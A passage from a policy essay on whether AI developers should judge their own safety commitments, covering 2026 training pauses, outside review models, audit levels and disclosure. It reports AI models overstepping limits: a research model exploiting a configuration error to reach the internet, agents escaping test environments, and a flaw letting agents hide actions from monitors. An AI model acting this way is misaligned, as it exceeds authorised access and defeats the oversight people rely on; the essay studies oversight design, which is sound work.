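Finally, a developer that expects an outsider to enforce its promises may make fewer of them. OpenAI's legal framework for California is much less specific than its voluntary one, which suggests that this already happens. Suppose a developer that judges itself promises to act in ten kinds of situation and does so in seven, but under an outside judge it would promise to act in only five and do so in all of them. The public would then be protected in two more kinds of situation when the developer judges itself, even though it breaks some of its promises.

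This is the hardest of the four arguments to answer. One reply is that people can plan around five promises that a developer always keeps, but not around the ten if they don't know which three it will break. Another is that a law can set a minimum, so that developers can't respond to enforcement by promising nothing. But neither reply shows that having an outside judge rule on every voluntary promise would make people safer.

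The other three arguments support something narrower than letting the developer judge itself. Speed is a reason to let a developer stop a training run on its own authority, but nobody needs to restart one within 30 minutes. Secrecy is a reason to have few judges and vet them carefully, but they need not be the developer's employees. The developer's superior knowledge is a reason to have it write the first assessment, but somebody else could still have the final say, just as an appeal court can overrule a trial judge who saw the witnesses.

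Vermeule's examples also involve checks that an AI company may not face. Voters can remove members of Congress. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment, a change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next House election, so members cannot be sure of benefiting from a rise they vote for. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule by promising that any loosening of its policy will apply only to models it has not yet started to train. The developer would still judge itself, but it would gain less from deciding in its own favour.

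### Decisions that cost the company something

If self-interest always decided these questions, developers would never stop work without being forced to. OpenAI and Anthropic did so several times in 2026.

In August OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, stopped about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models it meant to deploy, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that much of its Astra and cybersecurity research was still waiting to meet the new standard on 18 August. The company had written that it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its own standards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power a training run needs, which is a substantial permanent expense.

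OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. OpenAI later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

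Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). If a competitor is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up almost half of that lead. Anthropic also paused some general releases and, while testing continued, restricted its own staff's use of one model (IANS, *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*).

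These decisions are good evidence that developers will sometimes put safety ahead of a release date. They are also admissions that outsiders can mostly trust, because OpenAI had little reason to invent a problem with a product it was about to sell.

These cases are much weaker evidence about findings that no outsider hears of. The public knows when OpenAI's leaders stopped work, but not how often they rejected a proposal to stop. In the invented example above, the developer made 88 findings against its own interest and still missed 120 models that had crossed the threshold. Someone who saw only the 88 findings would think the developer very conscientious. To judge OpenAI fairly, a reviewer would need a list of everything the Safety Advisory Group recommended and what the leadership did about it.

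It is also unclear how far the decisions went against the companies' interests. OpenAI's August measures followed the attack on Hugging Face, when politicians and regulators were already asking questions, and carelessness might have hurt it more than losing two weeks of training. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its delay, so the same explanation does not apply. But its shares were up 8 percent around the time of the announcement, according to Financial Times figures cited in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). Share prices can rise for many reasons, but the delay does not seem to have alarmed investors much. Both companies also want common rules for the industry, and OpenAI cited its September pause as a reason for having them.

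Most of the decisions did not apply a trigger either. OpenAI's September pause followed a security failure, and Anthropic has not said that its policy required its delay. The August pause on Astra comes closest, because OpenAI acted while still unsure whether the model was Critical, as a careful outside judge would probably have ordered. That pause is the best evidence from 2026 for self-judgment.

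Anthropic's determination in November that it had met its research threshold is harder to interpret. The Financial Times reported it as the activation of part of Anthropic's policy just before the company's stock market listing, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). This could be a point in Anthropic's favour, because few companies want to announce a new danger just before selling shares. The finding also fits Anthropic's argument for changing its policy, since it came after the company had removed the most expensive consequence. But investors can sue a company that omits important facts from its listing documents, so Anthropic had a separate, legal reason to be candid, and one case isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

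### Who decides that work may resume

The companies also decided for themselves when to start again. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in August that work would stay stopped for as long as it took to meet the company's requirements (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). OpenAI had written those requirements itself, and it restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, the date given in *Path to Astra*.

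After the September incident, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them break out of their test environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and reported that it had found no easy route to the internet that agents could use without its monitors detecting them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

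That is a sensible way to test a repair, and the company was frank about what the agents had found. But it announced the restart only on 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders had no chance to object. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had publicly disclosed several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

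Anthropic will also judge for itself whether to end its delay. In a passage quoted by IANS, Amodei wrote of the company's progress by January, "We will extend the delay if we are not satisfied."

The decision to resume probably deserves more suspicion than the decision to stop. A company usually stops when the danger is fresh in everyone's mind. Weeks later the danger feels less urgent, while expensive computers are sitting idle and competitors are catching up. Speed is also no longer a good reason to avoid an outside check, because a few extra days would add little to a pause that has already lasted weeks. A developer that wants to keep the decision could at least write down, on the day it stops, the conditions for resuming, so that its staff choose them before the pressure to meet them builds up.

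### Self-judgment with a check on good faith

International trade law offers a compromise between letting the party bound judge itself and having someone else judge. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a state may break the usual rules to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as a war or other emergency in international relations. Governments argued for decades about whether the words "it considers" made the whole exception self-judging.

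A panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) answered the question in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia had restricted the movement of Ukrainian goods by road and rail across its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. When Ukraine complained, Russia invoked the exception, arguing that it alone could decide whether the exception applied and that the panel could not review its decision. The United States, which was not a party to the case, also argued that the panel could not review the matter.

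The panel disagreed and divided the clause into parts. It decided for itself whether there was an emergency and whether Russia had acted during it, because these were matters of fact. It let Russia decide which security interests were at stake and what was necessary to protect them, provided Russia did so in good faith. Russia therefore had to describe its interests clearly enough to show that they were genuine, and its measures had to be plausibly connected to them. A state would have to explain its interests in more detail if the situation was less like armed conflict.

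The panel ruled in Russia's favor. It found that Russia's relations with Ukraine had amounted to an emergency since 2014, and that restricting transit between the two countries was not an implausible response.

A state can also fail the test. In 2020 another panel applied it to Saudi Arabia, which had cut relations with Qatar. The panel accepted that stopping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers could plausibly serve Saudi security. It saw no such connection between security and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a channel that was pirating the broadcaster's programmes, so Saudi Arabia lost on that point.

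A reviewer could divide a safety commitment in much the same way:

| Question | In the transit dispute | In a dispute about an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What are the facts, and what does the text require? | The panel decides | The reviewer decides whether tests took place and what the framework means |
| What is at stake? | Russia decides, but must explain | The developer decides which dangers are most serious, but must explain |
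| What should follow? | Russia decides, unless its answer is implausible | The developer decides whether the model crossed the threshold, unless its finding is implausible |

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would no longer have had the final say on what its safeguard requirement meant. It could still have decided whether the model had long-range autonomy, but it would have had to explain why a lack of evidence was enough to conclude that the model lacked that ability when it had not been enough for hacking.

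Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold would probably have passed a check on good faith. The survey of 16 employees was weak evidence, but Anthropic had disclosed its reasoning, and the conclusion was not absurd. Such a check catches findings that nobody could sincerely have made, but it does little about the bias of honest people, so all 120 mistaken findings in the example above could pass. This is a serious limitation, because that bias was the main reason for distrusting self-judgment.

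The panel's sliding scale is a partial remedy. The more money or time a finding saves the developer, the more explanation a reviewer could require. A finding that a small model is harmless would need a paragraph, while one that spares the developer a six-month pause would need a full argument, including the best evidence against it.

A duty to give reasons can help even if the reviewer has no power over the result. In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), France refused to hand over a judicial file under a treaty that let it refuse if it considered its essential interests at risk. The International Court of Justice accepted that the reason France later gave fell within that clause. But it ruled that France had broken the treaty by not telling Djibouti its reasons, which the treaty also required. By that standard, Anthropic's November determination was incomplete, since the company did not publish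 the forecasts behind it.

Outside review doesn't work if the party bound ignores the reviewer. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled that the United States had not imposed its steel and aluminium tariffs during a war or similar emergency. The United States answered that the WTO had no authority to review its national security decisions, and refused to remove the tariffs in response to the rulings. An AI developer could reject an unwelcome review of a voluntary promise even more easily, unless it had already agreed to accept the result or the law required it to.

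Both companies now accept in principle that the industry needs something beyond each developer's own judgment. OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. It admits that interpreting a shared standard "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", but doesn't specify whose. Amodei would let regulators block both the training and the release of a model whose risks they consider unacceptable. Anthropic's policy makes its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer the judges of its own Risk Reports. In the same policy, Anthropic says it wants other judges in the long run because one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and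 which of those arguments are adequate.

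## How independent reviewers can be given the decision

Outsiders can do at least three different jobs under a safety commitment:

- Compliance review: checking whether the developer followed its own safety framework.
- Review of a risk assessment: judging whether the developer's argument about the danger is sound.
- Ruling on a trigger: deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold, with a result the developer must accept.

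Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 shows the difference between checking compliance, reviewing a risk assessment and ruling on a threshold. A compliance reviewer could have checked whether Anthropic gave the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, as its policy requires. METR reviewed part of the risk assessment and agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low. But nobody outside the company had the job of ruling on whether the models had crossed the research threshold. Anthropic's finding therefore stood, even though METR thought it "plausible" that they had.

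Anyone setting up a review also has to decide who picks the reviewer, who pays, what the reviewer may see and publish, and whether the result is binding. One bad choice can make the review much less useful even if the others are good. For example, the developer might be able to replace a reviewer who has complete access after an unwelcome finding, or a fully independent reviewer might have access only to the public version of the model.

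### Compliance reviews

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, compare the options for a company that wants an outsider to check whether it follows its framework. They combine the options into three packages:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | The same, plus a firm that tests AI models | The same, plus specialists in several fields |
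| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes, public statements | Also internal procedures and reports, and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | Short checklist of controls | Detailed checklist of controls |
| Public result | That a review took place | Pass or fail overall | Summary report |
| If the company fails | No delay | Delay some actions until a few key areas are fixed | Delay some actions until more key areas are fixed |
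| Timing | When the company chooses | Yearly | Yearly |

They think leading companies could manage either of the two lighter packages for a first review.

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the central factual question was whether OpenAI had completed a report on its safeguards against misalignment. A reviewer using the minimalist package would read board minutes and organisation charts and might never learn the answer, while one using the more ambitious package would ask for the report and quickly find out.

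The reviewer would still have to know whether the framework required that report. In the two fuller packages, the company or a firm it hires turns the framework into a checklist before the review begins. If OpenAI had written its own reading of the framework into the checklist, the reviewer would have ticked the box without considering the critics' reading. In a review meant to settle such a dispute, the reviewer should write the checklist, or the checklist should at least be published beforehand.

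Even the comprehensive package lets the company decide what happens next. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could delay certain actions until it has fixed its failures, but could also choose which of the reviewer's findings it agrees with. They also distinguish compliance from adequacy, because a developer can comply perfectly with a weak framework.

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to commission an outsider about once a year to assess whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could catch a late test like the one in 2024 but could not find that Anthropic had drawn the wrong conclusion from a test.

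### How much an audit can rule out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe how much the auditor has checked for itself rather than taken on trust.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Very rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, a little internal information | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
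| AAL-2 | Months | Also samples of training logs, decision records, staff interviews | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years | All models, and any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

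"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It describes the two highest levels as not yet feasible.

An assurance level is easy to confuse with a standard of proof. Suppose an AAL-2 auditor is 95 percent confident that a model is below a threshold, assuming the company provided the right model and honest records. If there is a 10 percent chance that the company concealed a model above the threshold, confidence drops to about 86 percent (0.95 × 0.9). A drafter who requires 95 percent confidence and pays for an AAL-2 audit may therefore not get it. An auditor who has to assume good faith also cannot settle an accusation that the company hid something.

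METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 and probably came close to AAL-2 on one question, research speed, but it did not audit the company as a whole.

### Anthropic's external-review clause

Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviews of its Risk Reports, and several of the terms are good. Anthropic must consult its board about the choice of reviewer and get approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which gained this power in April 2026. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its staff on the project can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those staff can't have close personal ties there. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on working with companies like it. Reviewers see everything except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing. They may publish whatever they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them,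 as long as they protect confidential information.

The timing is weaker because the outside review begins after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. They then send the report to the board and the Trust, and the reviewer receives it within a week of that. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days, so a reviewer who takes the full time comments up to 37 days after the board got the report. Anthropic says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's and may require this later.

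The policy does not oblige Anthropic to answer the reviewer, change the report or hold back a model, so the review is advisory, though other people can read it. Anthropic wants reviewers' judgments to carry weight with the public and its own staff, and calls the practice an experiment.

Anthropic must commission a review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is also significantly redacted. The company's own findings determine whether both conditions are met. The redaction condition is fairly easy to meet, because any one of four parties inside Anthropic's governance can find that the redactions are significant. But a model is highly capable only "if we conclude" that it has crossed the research threshold. If Anthropic denies that a model has crossed it, the clause doesn't apply, so an outsider who thinks the denial is wrong can't use the clause to test it.

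Anthropic based the November determination on what it expected from future models, but the clause applies to a model that has already crossed the threshold. The wording therefore allows Anthropic to argue that it has no such model yet and that its next Risk Report, due by about the middle of February 2027, needs no outside review. Relying on that argument would look bad, and Anthropic may well commission a review anyway.

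The strongest part of the arrangement is the Trust's power to request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, whatever the executives have concluded. But such a review may be private, and the reviewers' comments are still non-binding. Researchers at GovAI thought that the new reports improved transparency but "still largely rely on self-reporting". A simple fix would be to require outside review of every Risk Report, so that nobody would have to make a finding first.

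### What METR's reviews have changed

Before this clause existed, METR (2025) had assessed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage people's work in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged that risk to be very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. METR had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations. It received the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees.

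Anthropic's team largely agreed with METR and the internal critics but did not endorse every concern. According to Anthropic's announcement, the team thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but it chose to publish without waiting. That is a reasonable way to handle advice, but if METR's view had been binding, the process would have needed a rule for settling disagreements.

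The next review, of Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, had a more visible effect. METR read the unredacted version and got answers to more than two dozen questions about it (METR, 2026). Anthropic then sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR published reviews of both versions on 12 March. METR said it expected the public report to change to match the revision, and promised an updated review if any further changes affected its opinions (METR, 2026).

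METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report in the same way. It published an original review and then an *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), and again expected the public text to change. The updated review also reuses evidence from METR's sabotage review, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the sabotage report.

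METR, an outside reviewer with no formal power, either got Anthropic to reconsider what it had written or reviewed it while Anthropic was already doing so. Outsiders can't easily tell how many of the revisions METR prompted. There is no public sign that any of these reviews delayed a release, and Opus 4.6 had been on sale for about a month when the March reviews appeared.

METR's review of the research section also suggests that reviewers need to run their own tests. A reviewer who could only assess the company's argument would have had to reject a conclusion that was probably true.

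### Who should choose and pay the reviewer

The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly put about half of the plants (233, according to the research funder 3ie) under a new system with four changes:

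- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the real cost of the work.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the readings, which suggests that auditors did not take some of them. Among plants that still chose their own auditors, 29 percent of readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, and many of these were just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, a fall of 23 percentage points. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average,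 and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

Some auditors in Gujarat worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more honestly under one than the other. Who had hired the auditors mattered more than which firm did the work. This is relevant to AI because companies tend to answer doubts about a reviewer by pointing to its reputation.

The rest carries over less well. The experimenters introduced the four changes together, so nobody can tell how much random assignment or central payment achieved alone, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other industries. In Gujarat, a second team could repeat an auditor's measurement within a couple of weeks. AI reviewers could check test results the same way, and an AAL-2 audit includes reproducing a sample of the company's tests. But no repeat measurement can check a reviewer's judgment of whether it is "plausible"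 that automation caused a doubling of progress, so reviewers can't be paid a bonus for accuracy on that question.

Gujarat's regulator also punished plants whose readings were far above the limit, which is presumably why the dirtiest plants responded most. An honest review of a voluntary promise carries no such penalty.

A weak version of the reform would cost little. Several developers could pay into one fund, and someone other than the developer under review could assign the reviewer from an agreed list. Brundage and colleagues would ban audited companies from paying their auditors, but only at AAL-3 and above. The Gujarat results are a reason to start lower, because auditors at the lower levels take more of the company's claims on trust, and one who is friendly to the company could more easily miss problems.

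### Two bodies built to rule on a trigger

Financial markets already use outsiders to decide whether a condition has been met. A credit default swap works roughly like insurance on a loan or bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower suffers a "credit event" such as bankruptcy or a forced restructuring. Buyers and sellers disagree about borderline cases. Since 2009, regional Determinations Committees have settled these cases with a single decision that applies to the whole market.

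As designed, each committee has 15 voting members: ten represent banks that deal in the contracts and five represent investors. A trader can submit a question, but the committee takes it up only if a member supports it. Twelve of the 15 must agree before the committee can rule on whether a credit event has occurred. If they don't, the question goes to three outside experts. All three must disagree with the committee to reverse a clear majority, but two are enough if the committee was closely divided.

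On 1 March 2012, during the largest sovereign restructuring in history, the European committee ruled unanimously that Greece had not yet had a credit event. Eight days later Greece used new legal powers to force reluctant bondholders into its debt exchange, and the committee ruled unanimously that this was a credit event. Sellers of protection then had to pay. The first ruling annoyed many buyers, but it was quick, and it didn't prevent the committee from ruling differently on new facts.

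The committee members are hardly impartial, because their firms trade the contracts. The design relies on their opposed interests, a high majority requirement and outside experts for hard cases. A committee of AI developers would lack that balance of interests. Anthropic's rivals might all gain from a finding that forced it to stop, or they might all prefer lenient findings so that no developer had to stop. The existing committees also work mostly from public information and fairly precise definitions, neither of which is available for AI thresholds.

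Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI gave it certain rights that would end when OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). In October 2025, the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Until then, Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and the exclusive right to sell access to its models through a cloud interface. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

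OpenAI would gain from an early finding and Microsoft from a late one, so each had a reason to challenge weak evidence. The default was also clear, since Microsoft's rights continued while the panel deliberated, though one of those rights would end by 2030 even without a finding. But the companies do not appear to have published who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see or how sure they would have to be.

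Only OpenAI could start the process. The panel could reject a premature declaration of AGI, but it could not declare AGI if OpenAI said nothing. That suits a commercial deal in which the developer wants to declare success. Under a safety commitment, crossing a threshold brings duties, so the developer would usually rather not declare it. A panel copied from this agreement would guard against premature declarations, when the more likely problem is a developer that does not declare a crossing at all.

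The panel probably no longer has a role. On 27 February 2026 the companies stated that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that was meant to be simpler and more predictable, and the rights and payments that had depended on AGI now appear to run to fixed dates. As far as outsiders know, the panel never ruled on anything. Two companies can agree to drop a panel when it becomes inconvenient. If a panel is supposed to protect the public, someone representing the public should have to agree before the companies can abolish it.

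### The pledges and audit bills of 2026

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and see its models before release. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match it. An embedded evaluator learns about a problem much earlier than a reviewer who gets a finished report. Neither pledge appears to let the evaluator stop a training run or rule on whether a threshold has been crossed.

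On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so an auditor who finds a breach can report it to the company and its board but cannot make them act.

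Illinois's SB 315 concerns outside audits of frontier developers. In California, SB 813, as first drafted in 2025, would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits for injury or damage. The certifier's finding would have carried legal weight, but mainly in the developer's favour, and developers would have had a reason to seek out the most lenient certifier. The 2025 text of another Californian bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by them.

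These measures would mostly improve the choice of reviewers and the quality of their reviews, but would do much less to establish what a developer must do when a reviewer disagrees with it about a threshold.

### What the developer may do in the meantime

A developer can release a model before anyone rules on a dispute. Courts deal with this problem by issuing temporary orders. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training off California because it might injure whales. The Supreme Court sided with the Navy and held that someone who asks for such an order must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible.

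A critic of an AI developer could rarely meet that test. A 10 percent chance that a model could help cause a catastrophe makes the harm possible but not likely. For a conditional commitment, it makes more sense to compare the losses from a short wait with the harm it might prevent.

In the earlier example, missing a dangerous capability meant a loss of 19 units and a needless full pause meant a loss of 9, so a pause was worthwhile only if the chance of danger was above 32 percent. Suppose that pause would have lasted a year. Holding back a release for 45 days would then mean a loss of about 1.1 units (9 × 45 ÷ 365). If the hold prevents all the harm and the panel then rules correctly, the hold is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above about 5.5 percent (1.1 ÷ 20.1). A claim far too weak to justify a year-long pause can therefore justify a 45-day hold.

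The calculation depends on whether the developer can reverse the step. It cannot recall published model weights, and it may not be able to undo what a model did while helping to train its successor, but it can withdraw most other services within hours. An interim rule should therefore block irreversible steps and leave existing products on sale, unless there is specific evidence that a product is dangerous.

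If a hold were easy to get, critics could abuse it by filing one complaint after another. American courts usually make the person who wants a temporary order put up money to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong, but a watchdog group couldn't afford to cover an AI company's losses. It would be better to borrow from the credit committees and start the hold only once a panel member agrees that the question is serious, and to allow no second hold on the same evidence.

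### One disputed threshold, from complaint to appeal

The disagreement over Anthropic's July 2026 models is a realistic example. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of the research threshold of 2 times. Suppose Anthropic had agreed in advance to accept a panel's ruling, under a procedure and deadlines invented for this example.

1. Complaint (day 0). METR, the Trust or a group of employees may bring the question. They need specific evidence, and a figure of 1.97 is easily enough to meet the burden of production.
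2. Interim rule (day 2). A panel member finds the question serious. Anthropic keeps selling its current models but may not release a more capable one, or let one do large-scale research without supervision, until the panel rules.
3. Selection (day 5). An outside body draws three panellists by lot from a list of vetted experts, after removing anyone with a financial interest in Anthropic or its competitors. A common fund pays them.
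4. Access (day 10). The panellists read the unredacted report, the private figures and Anthropic's internal forecasts at its offices, and question its staff. If Anthropic withholds a record without good reason, they may assume that it was unfavourable.
5. Finding (day 35). The panel publishes its answer, its degree of confidence and any dissent. Anthropic and the complainant get the confidential reasons.
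6. Appeal (by day 49). Three other experts from the list may reverse the ruling if the panel misread the policy, treated one side unfairly or lacked important new evidence. They don't weigh the old evidence again.

The panel's answer would depend on the standard of proof that Anthropic had accepted. If the panel had to decide what was more likely than not, it would probably find that the models had not crossed the threshold, since 1.97 is below 2 and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards that view. If it had to treat the threshold as crossed unless Anthropic ruled this out, Anthropic would almost certainly lose, because an estimate so close to 2 does little to rule it out.

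The panel would also have to consider what Anthropic expected, because the threshold covers expected doublings as well as observed ones. METR's calculation concerns what had already happened. If Anthropic's staff had written in June that they expected to pass 2 times by the winter, that forecast could decide the case whatever the benchmark scores showed. This is a good reason to give the panel internal documents as well as test results.

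If the panel found against Anthropic, the hold would continue during the appeal. If it found for Anthropic, the hold would end immediately, unless the appeal panel saw a serious error and renewed the hold. This rule would keep a critic with a losing case from gaining two more weeks of delay just by appealing.

Giving outside reviewers the decision is worthwhile only if a ruling against Anthropic has some consequence. Under the current policy, crossing a threshold could require an outside review and make the promises about competitors apply, but it would not in itself require a pause.

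### Expertise, leaks, capture and delay

Few people can judge whether a commitment was triggered or breached, and most of them work for the developers. Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm as possible compliance reviewers and found that only evaluation firms such as METR had a high level of expertise in advanced AI. Evaluation firms had no experience conducting compliance reviews, which the big accounting firms do well, so Homewood and colleagues advise combining the two kinds of firm.

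The shortage limits what is possible, but perhaps less than people assume. Suppose that four developers each publish three major risk assessments a year, and that five specialists spend six weeks reviewing each one. That comes to 360 person-weeks a year, or about eight full-time specialists. Reviews on that scale seem feasible with a few well-paid recruits. Continuous oversight of every company at AAL-3 would take many more people. A dispute panel can also save effort by having METR or an embedded evaluator collect the evidence while others judge it, which is fairer too.

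Leaks are a real danger. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe a case in which someone from Amazon Web Services learned of a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data held by the bank Capital One. Companies can reduce the risk by using reading rooms, recording who opens each file and splitting the material between reviewers. Anthropic already allows different reviewers to see different sections of a Risk Report. When reviewers rule on whether a commitment was triggered, though, at least one of them should see all the relevant evidence, because the answer may depend on how the parts fit together.

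Reviewers can also become too friendly with the companies they review, even if they take no money from them. METR's best work depends on access that Anthropic can refuse next time, which gives METR a reason to soften its findings. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people moving between auditing and the industry in either direction, and standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A legal right of access would do more, since a reviewer could then publish a harsh finding without risking its future access.

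Homewood and colleagues warn that employees, too, may not tell reviewers about problems if they fear retaliation or if their pay depends on a release. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously. A panel could also accept anonymous evidence, though it would be harder to test.

The objection about delay is strongest where models become outdated quickly. METR spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's research and was still unsure about much of it, so a panel could decide in 35 days only if embedded evaluators had already gathered most of the evidence. The rules must also cover a panel that misses its deadline. If the hold ended then, a developer could win by handing over its records slowly, and if the hold continued, a divided panel could stop a company for months without finding anything against it. To make each side bear the consequences of its own delay, the rules could stop the clock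 for each day the developer is late with a record, and end the hold if the panel has the records and still can't decide in time.

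## What has to be disclosed for outsiders to test a claim

Until developers accept rulings from an outside panel, critics can test a developer's findings only against what it publishes. A finding that a model has not crossed a threshold is especially hard to test, because the evidence usually stays inside the company.

### What a critic needs to know

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scored 62 percent on a test of research skills and is therefore below the threshold. A critic can't do much with that number. The developer may have redefined the threshold a month ago, or its testers may have tried only the simplest prompts. To challenge the finding, the critic needs to know:

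- the wording of the threshold on the day of the decision, and any recent change to it
- the tests and their known weaknesses, including how hard the testers tried
- the results, and how uncertain the developer was about them
- any dissenting views among staff or outside reviewers
- the safeguards in place, with evidence that they were running
- the decision, its date, who made it and how sure they had to be.

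The wording and the date take almost no effort to publish, and a developer rarely has a good reason to withhold them. Developers are probably most likely to leave out dissent. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the system card for GPT-6 Astra, resigned in October 2026. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he agreed with other recently departed staff that the companies weren't being nearly careful enough. He was objecting to the culture rather than a particular finding, but anyone deciding how far to trust Astra's system card would have wanted to know his opinion.

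### What Anthropic published in August 2026

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 contained a finding of this kind, that its models had not met the threshold for automated research.

| What a critic needs | What Anthropic published | What outsiders still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the threshold | The new definition and how it had changed since February | Nothing important |
| Tests and weaknesses | That its best task-based tests were saturated | The figures behind its other indicators of research speed |
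| Results | That the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2" | Its central estimate, and its view that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2 |
| Dissenting views | A critical review of a different section, written by Claude | METR's disagreement, which METR published 12 weeks later |
| Safeguards | A description of its internal monitoring, with limitations | Independent evidence that the monitoring worked as described |
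| Decision and date | The facts as of 15 July, published on 14 August | How much doubt Anthropic would accept in such a finding |

The most serious gap was in the results. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR read the private version of the report, which was less certain than the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

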